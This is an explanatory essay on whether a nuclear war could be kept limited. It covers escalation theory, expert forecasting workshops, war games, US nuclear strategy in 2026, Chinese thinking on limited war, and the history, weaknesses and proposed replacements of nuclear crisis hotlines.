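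The other form of the objection is that if respectable people discuss how to fight a nuclear war in a controlled way, using nuclear weapons may come to seem more legitimate and the taboo against it may weaken. For example, James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Founders Pledge that some people on the American left don't want to admit that a nuclear war might be controllable, because others could use that to argue for new low-yield warheads or nuclear cruise missiles. Acton added that people on the right avoid the subject for fear of looking like Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film.

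Kahn's record shows that studying nuclear war need not lead to wanting more usable weapons. The Washington Examiner notes that he was an early supporter of a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He also opposed low-yield battlefield weapons, even if they proved militarily useful, because they would blur the line between nuclear and ordinary war. But Kahn is only one strategist. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert who reviewed the Founders Pledge analysis, recalled that enthusiasm for controlling escalation and for civil defence had been part of a way of thinking that appeared to drive the arms race.

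Worries about legitimacy are partly predictions about behaviour, so the break-even rule applies to them too. If talk of limited war weakened the taboo enough, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented. But part of the objection is about taking part in something wrong, and calculating deaths can't settle that. This moral objection applies much more to some measures than to others. Someone could consistently store grain but refuse to help a military choose less destructive targets, because choosing targets means helping to plan an attack that would still kill huge numbers of people.

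## Keeping a limited nuclear war limited

The case for trying to limit a nuclear war depends on how likely the war is to become all-out. That chance is 30% in the illustrations above, but strategists have argued about it since the 1950s. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki don't settle the question, because Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

A war between two nuclear powers can stop early only if both sides come to prefer stopping to firing again, and each believes the other does too. The proposals for limiting a war try to create that preference or make it easier for each side to recognise in the other.

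### How a nuclear war could stop

Governments that are bombing each other can't easily negotiate rules. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that they can settle on limits without talking, provided the limits are so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them. In the Korean War, American bombers mostly stayed south of the Yalu river, China left American bases in Japan alone, and nobody used nuclear weapons, though no treaty required any of this. A river works as a limit because it is hard to cross by accident or only a little. Schelling made the same point about poison gas in the Second World War. Everyone could understand a rule against using any gas, but allowing some would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

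The clearest line is between using no nuclear weapons and using any, but a limited nuclear war has already crossed it. Other possible limits include using the weapons only at sea, only against armed forces, or only outside the nuclear powers' own territory, and none of these is sharply defined. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a hard case in which a country explodes a small weapon high above international waters and calls it a test. The electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on nearby enemy warships but hurts nobody. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that country has used a nuclear weapon in war.

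Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes a more detailed scheme, a ladder of 44 rungs from a minor crisis to what he called spasm war, in which leaders fire everything without further thought. More than half the rungs lie above the first deliberate use of nuclear weapons, so leaders on Kahn's ladder have many places to stop after it. Strategists also took from the ladder the idea of *escalation dominance*, which means being stronger than the enemy at some level of fighting and at the levels above it, so that the enemy gains nothing by escalating. But the ladder helps only if both sides see roughly the same rungs. For example, an attacker may see a strike on an air base as modest, while people living nearby may see it as an attack on a city.

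*Small response options* are meant to give a president an alternative to doing nothing or destroying a country. A directive that President Nixon signed in 1974 told American planners to prepare limited strikes, to pace them so that the enemy had time to reconsider, and to leave some valuable targets unstruck but under threat, because an enemy that has already lost every city has little left to protect by stopping. The main technical objection is that radar can't show what an attacker intends or how powerful a warhead is. The American submarine warhead of about 8 kilotons flies on the same Trident missile as warheads many times more powerful, so a country that detects an incoming missile has to guess which kind it carries.

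Schelling also thought a small nuclear strike would work mainly by frightening the enemy with the danger of something worse. If so, making a limited strike less likely to escalate also makes it less likely to frighten the enemy into stopping.

*Restricted war aims* give the enemy a reason to accept a halt. A government that expects to be overthrown whatever it does loses little by firing again. Experts in the Carnegie workshops, described below, thought a threat to the Chinese regime, such as losing a war over Taiwan, would be especially likely to cause escalation. Yet threatening the regime is a standard way to deter first use. American policy is that a North Korean nuclear attack "will result in the end of that regime". That may well discourage Kim Jong Un from using a nuclear weapon, but if he used one anyway, he would have no reason under that policy to hold back from using more.

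*Sparing the enemy's leaders and command system* keeps someone in place who can order a halt and be obeyed. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the emperor's order helped persuade armies scattered across Asia to lay down their weapons. Killing the leaders may also set off the strike it was meant to prevent. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers their command. Attackers are still strongly tempted to strike leaders, because counterforce includes attacks on the command system. An attacker could also destroy that system by accident. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that command posts and communications were much more fragile than the weapons they controlled, so control would probably break down early in a nuclear exchange.

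Finally, the two sides need *terms for stopping*. Fred Iklé, who later became a senior Pentagon official, complained in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan the opening of a war in detail but hardly think about how to end it. The terms would probably have to be crude, such as a halt where the armies stand or a return to the old border, because nobody would have time to work out anything more detailed. They would also have to hold if one side attacked by mistake. A submarine that had not received the order could fire after the ceasefire, and the other side would have to decide whether to believe an apology. All this assumes that the governments can still reach each other and their own forces.

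None of the six mechanisms needs all the others, though they support each other. Small strikes, for example, are more likely to stay small if the enemy knows that its leaders are safe and knows what would end the war.

### The Carnegie workshops

The Carnegie study, by Jamie Kwong, Anna Bartoux and James Acton, is the most systematic attempt to find out what experts think about control. In 2024 they ran three one-day workshops, each on a conflict between the United States and one other country: North Korea (held in Washington), Russia (London) and China (Stanford). Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear policy experts, country specialists, skilled forecasters and a few psychologists and scientists. Thirty-six experts completed the exercise. Two of them attended more than one workshop, so there are 39 sets of answers.

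Each group received four short scenarios set in 2029. Every scenario began with 25 deaths, but they varied in who died, who struck first and whether anyone had meant to. In one, the United States announces that it will put nuclear weapons back in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise, the allies destroy the battery that fired, and North Korea then hits the air base where builders are preparing the storage vault. The participants had to judge how far such a crisis would climb through six thresholds, where "the adversary" is North Korea, Russia or China:

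| Threshold | What happens | What participants argued about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The opening crisis, with 25 deaths | How much it shapes what follows |
| 1 | 100 more deaths | Whether it matters more who dies or how suddenly |
| 2 | The adversary puts nuclear forces on alert | Whether this comes before or after the 100 deaths |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region | Whether a country winning with ordinary weapons would bother |
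| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon | Whether it would take an extreme threat to the United States itself |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon on a US state | Whether a conventional attack on its nuclear forces could provoke this |

Participants wrote down the chance that the crisis would escalate from each threshold to the next. They could also add jumps, for example from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. They discussed their reasons with the group but kept their numbers private so that they wouldn't influence each other's estimates. The researchers then used these numbers to calculate each participant's probability that the crisis would end at each threshold.

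The answers differed by many orders of magnitude. The gap was widest in a China scenario, where the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of reaching threshold 5 differed by a factor of about 100 billion billion. If the scenario ran once a second, such an attack would take 11 seconds on average by one participant's estimates, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. A participant who gives each step a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000 for all five, while one who gives each step a 1% chance arrives at 1 in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times smaller. Kwong and colleagues think the very smallest estimates all mean roughly that the event is too unlikely to consider. But the difference between 10% and 1% at each step is a real disagreement that a president would want to know about. Participants'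 fields of expertise were unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

Participants also disagreed about the route to all-out war. Since a crisis can cross or skip each of the four thresholds between the opening crisis and an attack on a US state, there are 16 possible pathways. In discussion, most participants stressed how unpredictable escalation is. Yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow the pathway each considered most likely. If all 16 were equally likely, that figure would be about 6%. For every scenario, the group named at least five different pathways as the most likely. In one North Korean case, one participant was almost certain that an all-out war would come in a single leap from the opening crisis, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in turn.

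In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought that once the first nuclear weapon had been used, the war was most likely to stop at the adversary's regional use, less likely to stop after American use, and least likely to reach a US state. The Carnegie Endowment calls this view optimistic, and it is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to limit a war. In another 19% of cases, their estimates implied that the adversary was more willing to run nuclear risks than the United States, and in 10% the reverse. The three other orderings, including the fully pessimistic one in which an attack on a US state is the most likely ending, made up only about one case in twenty.

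This optimism is weaker than it sounds. If someone uses a nuclear weapon, the chances of the three endings must add up to 100%, so the least likely ending must have a chance below one in three. An attack on a US state could be the least likely ending and still have a 30% chance. Someone who accepted the 30% figure used in the illustrations above could therefore count as an optimist.

The definitions also favor the optimists. Any nuclear explosion outside a country's own territory counted as nuclear use, even a test in a remote place. Participants generally thought an adversary would most likely begin with a test or demonstration, and they doubted that the United States would respond with a nuclear explosion. A war that stops at a demonstration is much weaker evidence of control than one that stops after a strike on an army. On the other hand, threshold 5 serves as a proxy for all-out war,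 but it would include a single high-altitude explosion over Alaska, which might not lead to all-out war.

Participants also disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter after the first nuclear explosion. If it would, restricted aims should help, because a country fighting over something minor has less reason to go on. If national survival becomes the main concern instead, the original aims hardly matter. In 18 of the 39 sets of answers, participants ranked the three endings in the same order for all four scenarios. They used two different orders in 19 sets and three in the other two. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the scenarios to unfold very differently before nuclear use and identically afterwards. Another expected nearly the opposite.

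To find where reducing risk would help most, the researchers then calculated, for each step, how much the chance of reaching threshold 5 would fall if that step became 1% less likely. The fall is proportional to the share of the all-out risk that passes through the step. Suppose 60% of someone's all-out risk passes through every threshold and 40% skips the 100-deaths threshold, going straight from the opening crisis to a nuclear alert. Making the first step 1% less likely then lowers the total by 0.6%, while making the last step 1% less likely lowers it by the full 1%, because both pathways use it.

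Three steps ranked highest on average: from American nuclear use to an attack on a US state, from the adversary's regional use to American use, and from an alert to regional use. The first two come after the first nuclear use. The ranking was fairly similar in all three workshops, although the experts disagreed about much else. The method itself produces part of that agreement, because later steps lie on more of the pathways that end at threshold 5. The ranking also doesn't account for what a 1% cut would cost.

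That last gap turned out to be serious. The researchers told participants which step mattered most by their own numbers and asked for one practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled to name one, especially for steps near the top of the ladder. Most suggested measures to prevent first use, which they probably would have proposed without the exercise. Recommendations included a promise to use nuclear weapons only to deter or answer nuclear attack, better conventional forces and missile defences, assurances to North Korea, hotlines, and more study of how to manage escalation. The one promising target lower on the ladder was early alerting of nuclear forces. So the workshops support the claim that work on limiting a war is neglected, but give less support to the claim that it is tractable.

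### War games

Unlike forecasters, players in a war game have to make decisions and deal with the other side's response. The best-known game about limited nuclear war is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in 1983 with real war plans. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part. Political scientist Paul Bracken reports in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the American side tried limited nuclear strikes, but the Soviet team did not see them as an invitation to stop and responded with a massive attack. The game ended with half a billion people dead in the first exchanges and at least as many likely to die later from radiation and hunger. Bracken writes that officials afterwards dropped several ideas about limited strikes.

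Proud Prophet shows that well-informed people using the real plans could lose control of a war. It can't show how often that would happen, because it was a single game and the Soviet team was made up of Americans guessing what Soviet leaders would do. The players also had no reason to fear for their own families, and that fear might make real leaders more careful or more desperate.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has run smaller games about Taiwan. In *Dangerous Straits* (2022), set in 2027, the Chinese team exploded a nuclear weapon off Hawaii as a demonstration, which fits the Carnegie participants' view of how nuclear use would probably begin. The think tank's *Over the Brink* (2024) also used exercises, these about a long war, and treated limited nuclear strikes on military targets in the Pacific as a real possibility that the United States was poorly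 prepared for. Such exercises are good at revealing moves that planners had not considered, but their designers choose the starting conditions, and a handful of runs can't establish how likely an outcome is.

A war game provides better evidence when it is repeated. For *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a war game about Taiwan that included nuclear weapons 15 times. Three of the games ended in a nuclear holocaust. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese team faced a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. *Confronting Armageddon* concluded that offering such an opponent a face-saving way out mattered much more than nuclear threats. This is some of the better evidence for restricting war aims. The three holocausts don't mean that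 the real risk is 20%, because the players, scenario and rules were similar each time.

An experimental game gives comparable teams different conditions so that researchers can see what one change does. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer did this with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some knew that their own system might be vulnerable, and others had both conditions or neither. Teams that felt sure of their hack attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear of being hacked was less dangerous and did not push teams into striking first. These results suggest that a nuclear war could be harder to end, because players who can disable the other side's command system will be tempted to do so, even though they may later need somebody there to order a halt. The design shows cause and effect better than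 Proud Prophet's did, but most of the players were not the people who would make the decisions in a war.

Researchers have also run such games with language models in place of people, but how a model plays is weak evidence of what a president would do.

### The 2026 Nuclear Strategy Review

The US government is reconsidering how much to rely on limited nuclear options. Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* that on 17 March a Pentagon official told Congress about a "nuclear strategy review", which replaces the broader Nuclear Posture Review of recent administrations. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, leads the new review with Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces.

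Colby explained the reasoning at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. A regional war, for instance over Taiwan, would not threaten the existence of the United States. A president who could answer a small nuclear strike only with a huge one would therefore either cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, refuse to act. An enemy who expected the president to refuse might risk the small strike. Colby wants smaller options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby is more worried about a local war in which some nuclear use escalates than about a mass attack on the United States. Correll told reporters that more varied weapons would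 make enemies less willing to consider nuclear use in a region in the first place.

The first Trump administration made the same argument in its 2018 posture review, which said that low-yield options would "raise the nuclear threshold", as quoted in CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*. The other half of the plan is more recent. NBC News reported that the new review would give less weight to damage limitation. Colby told the conference that neither the United States nor China can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

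Some supporters of a larger arsenal object that these two halves are inconsistent. They argue that a threat to use a few small weapons is credible only if the United States would also win at every higher level of conflict, which is Kahn's idea of escalation dominance. Ankit Panda, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that the choice of regional weapons suggests the United States won't try, at least in the short term, to maintain damage-limiting forces against Russia and China at once. Panda expects the problem to return later.

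The Arms Control Association, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, takes nearly the opposite view. Kimball and Liang, writing for the association in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), would welcome an end to the damage-limitation requirement, which they think makes arsenals larger and gives rivals a reason to fire early. But they strongly oppose building more tactical weapons. The United States already has the B61-12 bomb and the low-yield submarine warhead, and two new cruise missiles are on the way. Kimball and Liang also say nobody can guarantee that even the smallest use of nuclear weapons would stay limited.

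That last point is true, but it doesn't answer Colby, who speaks only of a chance. Their better argument is about first use. Colby and Correll said the United States would not change its policy on when to use nuclear weapons, which allows it to use them first in some emergencies. They gave little sign of whether new weapons were meant to start a nuclear exchange or respond to one. Colby's earlier writing makes that a reasonable question. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), Colby predicted in 2014 that Washington might turn to nuclear weapons if its conventional forces were too weak. In 2022 Colby recommended limited nuclear strikes on things the Chinese government values, chosen to avoid provoking massive retaliation.

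If the new options are only for answering an enemy's nuclear strike, they might reduce both the chance of nuclear war and its size. If they make it easier for a president to use nuclear weapons first, they might make a nuclear war smaller but more likely, and the break-even rule applies. The earlier illustration assumed a 10% chance of nuclear war and a 30% chance that it becomes all-out, with 30.7 million expected deaths. If better options cut the 30% to 24%, expected deaths would fall to 24.8 million. But a rise in the chance of nuclear war from 10% to about 12.4% would cancel the gain. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a president with more options would use them.

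A forecast by Open Nuclear Network (2026), which works to reduce nuclear risk, gives the critics uncertain support. Its forecasters put the baseline risk of a US–China nuclear conflict at 1.3%, and associated the forward deployment of American nuclear weapons in the region with a rise in the chance of nuclear use from 1.1% to 3.4%. They also expected acute crises to make such deployments much more likely, so some of the rise may reflect the crisis rather than the weapons. Kwong and colleagues also warn that quoting such risks to two significant figures suggests more precision than anyone has.

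Other experts and parts of Congress want to go further than the Pentagon has announced. In May, five former officials from both parties offered advice on the review in *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). They called for a nuclear missile that F-35 fighters could fire from a distance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would authorise new ground- and air-launched tactical missiles.

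Colby has said the Pentagon will not release the review, though the law requires a report to Congress before revised guidance on using nuclear weapons takes effect. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published Senate testimony from September in which Colby confirmed that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans. Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, quotes them calling tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction". They want written answers by 15 December, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in the Greek defence magazine article *ΗΠΑ*.

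### Whether China believes in limits

For a nuclear war to stay limited, both sides must believe that it can. The Chinese experts mentioned earlier, whom Cunningham and Fravel studied in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), did not believe a nuclear war could be kept limited, and China had not developed plans for fighting a limited one. But many of these experts were confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional, because both governments would be too afraid to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham and Fravel worried that this confidence might lead Chinese leaders to escalate a conventional war quite far in the belief that it was safe, while Americans saw the same moves as steps towards nuclear use.

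The Chinese doubts are both an advantage and a risk for Colby's plan. Before a war, they help to deter China from using nuclear weapons. But if the United States used a small one, a Chinese leader might not recognise the strike as limited and might have no response of a similar size prepared. China could then do nothing or respond with something much larger, and an American planner can't tell in advance which it would do.

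Chinese thinking about limited nuclear war may be changing along with China's arsenal. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military judged that Beijing probably wants lower-yield warheads so that it can answer a limited strike in proportion. If that is right, some Chinese planners now take the possibility of a limited nuclear exchange seriously, or at least want to be ready for a limited American strike. Cunningham's book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) argues that China has mostly sought leverage from conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons instead of threatening to use nuclear weapons first. The two views are compatible, because a country can prepare a small nuclear reply without planning to strike first.

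The Carnegie participants tended to see China as cautious and likely to avoid crises serious enough to go nuclear, but the China workshop had the smallest share of participants who were optimistic about controlling a war after the first nuclear use. One possible reason is that participants expected the conventional balance to shift in China's favour by 2029, which could make the United States more willing than China to take nuclear risks. One of their suggestions was that Washington acknowledge that the two countries are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, which it has traditionally refused to do. Colby's remark that nobody can dominate comes close to such an acknowledgement. A formal statement would cost little, and it would give Chinese leaders one less reason to mistake a limited strike for the start of an attempt to disarm them.

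## Hotlines that work after a nuclear detonation

An offer to stop a nuclear war helps only if it reaches the enemy's leaders in time. A *hotline* is a direct line between two governments, kept ready for emergencies. Before a war, leaders can use it to clear up misunderstandings. After a nuclear explosion, they need it to say that a launch was an accident, prove who is speaking, propose a halt, and confirm that both sides have accepted the same terms. Without confirmation, a government that has accepted a ceasefire can't tell whether the enemy knows, so it may keep its missiles ready to fire.

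### One accidental explosion, minute by minute

Suppose a Russian crew fires one short-range missile by mistake during a crisis, and its warhead explodes over an American air base in Europe. Within five minutes, Russian leaders have learned of the mistake and American leaders know the weapon was Russian. The table shows how the next 45 minutes might go.

| Minutes after the explosion | Without a working line | With a working line |
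|---|---|---|
| 6 | Moscow tries its embassy and ordinary telephones, but the networks are overloaded | Moscow sends a prearranged message: the launch was an accident and no more missiles are coming |
| 8 | Russian forces go on alert in case the United States retaliates | Washington decodes the message, and a receipt goes back |
| 12 | American satellites detect the alert, which looks like preparation for a second strike | Washington begins a message demanding that Russian bombers stay on the ground, where satellites can check |
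| 22 | The US president orders one low-yield strike on the Russian missile base | Moscow reads the demand and grounds the bombers |
| 35 | The American warhead lands, and Moscow doesn't know whether more will follow | Moscow's reply arrives, proposing that neither side fire again |
| 47 | Russia fires at a second American base | Washington's acceptance arrives, and Moscow confirms it |

The events are invented, but the pace of the messages is based on *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and Technology for Global Security. It estimates that a simple hotline built to survive a war would need about ten minutes per message at best to start the device, type, send, decode, read and do a first translation. At that speed, agreeing on a halt takes most of an hour, while an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. The prearranged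 message at minute 6 therefore matters most. Both sides have agreed its meaning and translated it in advance, so it gets through quickly and gives Washington a reason to wait for the rest.

A message sent over a working hotline may still be false. Moscow would send the same words if it had fired on purpose and wanted to delay American retaliation, so Washington in this example asks for something that satellites can check.

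Today's hotline would probably still work in this case, because the explosion leaves both capitals standing. Keeping a line open after dozens of explosions would be much harder.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

The two superpowers set up the first nuclear hotline because they had struggled to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis. Ruhl's *Call me, maybe?*, a Founders Pledge report on hotlines, recounts how Soviet diplomats in Washington handed their telegrams to a messenger and could only hope he would go straight to the Western Union office. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, once answered Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow.

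The Americans proposed a direct line in December 1962, and it opened on 30 August 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls it the first Cold War agreement aimed at nuclear dangers. The first version connected teletype machines, which print typed messages, because officials expected live speech to cause translation errors and heated exchanges. Later versions did not use a red telephone either.

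The early line was fragile. A Finnish farmer accidentally cut the cable with a plough in 1965. Donelan (2022), in *Washington–Moscow Direct Communications Link*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, says a bulldozer near Copenhagen and a manhole fire in Baltimore also disrupted the line. Static and odd weather sometimes put it out of action, according to TIME's *Untangling the Hot Line*.

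The two countries agreed to add satellite links in 1971, but these only began working in 1978. Fax had replaced the teletypes by 1986, and email followed in 2008. Donelan says the line has since run over two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable, partly on commercial equipment. If so, a plough that cut the cable would no longer disconnect the line.

Neither government has published a list of the times it used the line. Known occasions include Kennedy's assassination, the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 and the India–Pakistan war of 1971, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War*. When the institute wrote, there was no public sign that anyone had used the line over Ukraine.

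### Whether the equipment would survive

In 1983 a group at Harvard warned that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Ball (1991), in *Improving Communications Links between Moscow and Washington*, agreed that it couldn't be relied on to control or end a nuclear war. Ball wrote that the line was "not designed to survive or function in a war environment" and that its main parts had essentially no protection against blast, other nuclear effects or jamming. Ball added that most deaths in a large war would probably come after the line had failed.

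The hotline's terminals are in or near the two capitals, which are among the most likely targets. Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, noted in 1987 that the hotline could work only if both sides spared the capitals. Even then, an explosion high above the atmosphere could disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, anti-satellite weapons could destroy the satellites, and the operators might be dead. Ball proposed two satellites used only for the hotline, with fixed and mobile ground stations, fibre-optic cables between them, and high-frequency radio as a backup.

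Nobody outside government knows how much of this still holds, because the technical details are secret, and Ruhl warns that Ball's verdict may be out of date. Newer warnings are less specific. *Last Chance* says parts of today's nuclear command systems will probably fail under real stress, but that judgement is about each country's links to its own forces and isn't based on a test of the hotline. Ruhl found no public evidence that governments were making the hotline tougher. They do spend heavily on protecting their own command links, and Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that the same methods might well protect a line to the enemy. Ball's 35-year-old article is still the main public evidence, so it is reasonable to suspect, but not to be sure, that the hotline would fail in a large war.

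### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the Chinese detained its crew. The two countries had set up a line between their presidents a few years earlier. American officials tried repeatedly to reach China's leaders on it, but nobody responded. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone in very difficult cases.

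In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between the two countries' military commanders. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained that hotlines to China had rung "endlessly in empty rooms". Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen military channels, but progress was slow.

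Ruhl has no good explanation for the silence. China may find it useful to keep an opponent guessing, or its leaders may not have thought these incidents serious enough. They might answer after a nuclear explosion, but an American president couldn't count on it. A government that doesn't usually answer during small crises may also be slow to answer during a large one.

China isn't the only country to leave a hotline unused. In 1983 some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, but there is no known hotline message about it. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan reportedly prepared to strike back, and the two countries reportedly never activated their hotline, although it was meant for almost exactly this kind of accident. The best counterexample is from December 1984, when the Soviet Union supposedly used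 the hotline to warn Washington about a stray missile that came down in Finland, but that account seems to go back to a British tabloid.

In the known crises, hotlines have failed more often because people didn't use them than because the equipment broke. The known breakdowns, such as the one caused by a farmer's plough, came at quiet moments. This record can't show what would happen in a nuclear war, because there hasn't been one since the first hotline opened. After a single accident, people's willingness to answer probably matters more than hardened electronics. After many explosions both would matter, but engineers can improve only the electronics.

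Ruhl therefore recommends finding out whether hotlines work, and why China doesn't answer, before paying for tougher ones. This research could include unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, or experimental war games in which only some teams have a line to the enemy. Ruhl estimates that each game would cost $25,000 to $50,000, so the $10 million for one engineering project would buy at least 200 games.

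### A hotline built for nuclear war

CATALINK, a name that combines "cataclysm" and "link", is the most detailed public design for a hotline that could outlast the first explosions. It grew out of a suggestion that Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, made at a meeting at Stanford in 2019. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, runs the project, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how a message would travel.

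A leader types a message on the Puck, a small, deliberately simple computer that encrypts it. A second component, the Broker, routes the message through the internet, satellites, cables or radio, depending on what still works. The fallback is a *mesh network* called ROCCS, in which many relays pass messages along and route around any that fail. Within minutes the other leader gets an alert, checks that the message is genuine and confirms receipt. *Last Chance* favours putting the relays at sea, where regulators would object least and the network would be hardest to destroy. It also recommends running the network all the time, because unused emergency equipment tends to fail when it is needed. Constant encrypted traffic would also hide when leaders were talking.

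The system's security depends on keys, long secret codes that leaders would exchange in person before any crisis. The first version carries only text, so no one could fake a leader's voice. The design is public, and each country would build its own devices with chips it trusts, since neither Russia nor China is likely to give its president an American-made device.

The institute says that an impostor would have to steal a leader's key. But a valid key proves only that the sender has it, not that the president is still alive or acting freely. *Last Chance* suggests distress codes to warn that someone has compromised the system. A leader who takes over after a strike would also need a key. n2vi's *hotline*, the project's public code page, would limit CATALINK to heads of government and their official successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat the purpose.

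In 2020 the planners estimated that a first Puck would cost $10–12 million and two years of work on the network $18–22 million, for a total of about $28–34 million. They put off estimating the cost of building and running a permanent network. For comparison, Ruhl's figures put US spending on its own nuclear command and communications at about $4 billion a year.

The plan also called for the network to launch after two years, but CATALINK is far behind schedule. The code has exchanged a few messages, but its own page describes it as "still a long way from a product", and engineers are still developing the prototype. Switzerland and Germany, neither of which has nuclear weapons, have promised the Institute for Security and Technology support through 2027. The institute's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) says that the system will need the backing of most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them,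 to become a global hotline. The institute was still seeking that backing in April. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that participants at a workshop in Washington advised the team to bring in Russian and Chinese engineers and to consider satellite networks like Starlink as a model for when equipment on the ground is damaged.

CATALINK could also send one message to several leaders at once, which no existing hotline between nuclear powers can do. In a war between India and Pakistan, for example, the United States, Russia and China might want to tell each other, perhaps after losing satellites, that they were staying out. The nine nuclear-armed countries form 36 pairs, and the institute counts only eight with a hotline meant for nuclear crises. Ruhl thinks adding more of these two-country lines would do little good, because the most dangerous rivals already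 have one. But North Korea and Israel are not on the institute's list, and a war between North Korea and the United States is one of the more likely ways a nuclear weapon could go off.

### What the leaders promised at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks.

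The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had listed useful things the summit could produce. They included better political and military crisis channels between the United States and China, and talks on warning each other before missile tests, as the United States and Russia already do. The statement contains neither, but it does contain a promise to talk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had said that even a commitment to start dialogues would be significant if clear instructions came with it.

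Earlier promises of this kind didn't last. China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington broke off its talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a few weeks after both had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war. More encouragingly, in remarks released before the meeting, Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two cut their arsenals deeply before it will negotiate. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to ask why China doesn't answer its hotlines, and to agree on a few prearranged messages, which would need no new equipment.

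### Deception, threats and brinkmanship

An attacker could destroy one important base, claim over the hotline that it was an accident, and use the delay to prepare the next strike. Ambassadors can lie too, but a hotline lets the lie arrive within minutes, while the victim is deciding whether to fire back. The danger depends largely on how much the victim loses by waiting. A false apology is much more dangerous to a country whose weapons might not survive a second strike than to one with missile submarines safely at sea, which can spend an hour checking and still retaliate the next day.

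Leaders have also used the Moscow line for threats. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war they exchanged about twenty messages. By Ruhl's count, 86% were attempts to manage the crisis and about 5% were threats. In the one serious threat, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe" unless Israel stopped fighting within hours, and President Johnson moved the US 6th Fleet closer to Syria. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment, while Ball believed the same exchange may have prevented a confrontation. Kissinger later wrote of using the line in 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. But a threat can still be useful information. Without the hotline, Johnson might have learned how angry Moscow was from the movement of Soviet forces and had less time to react.

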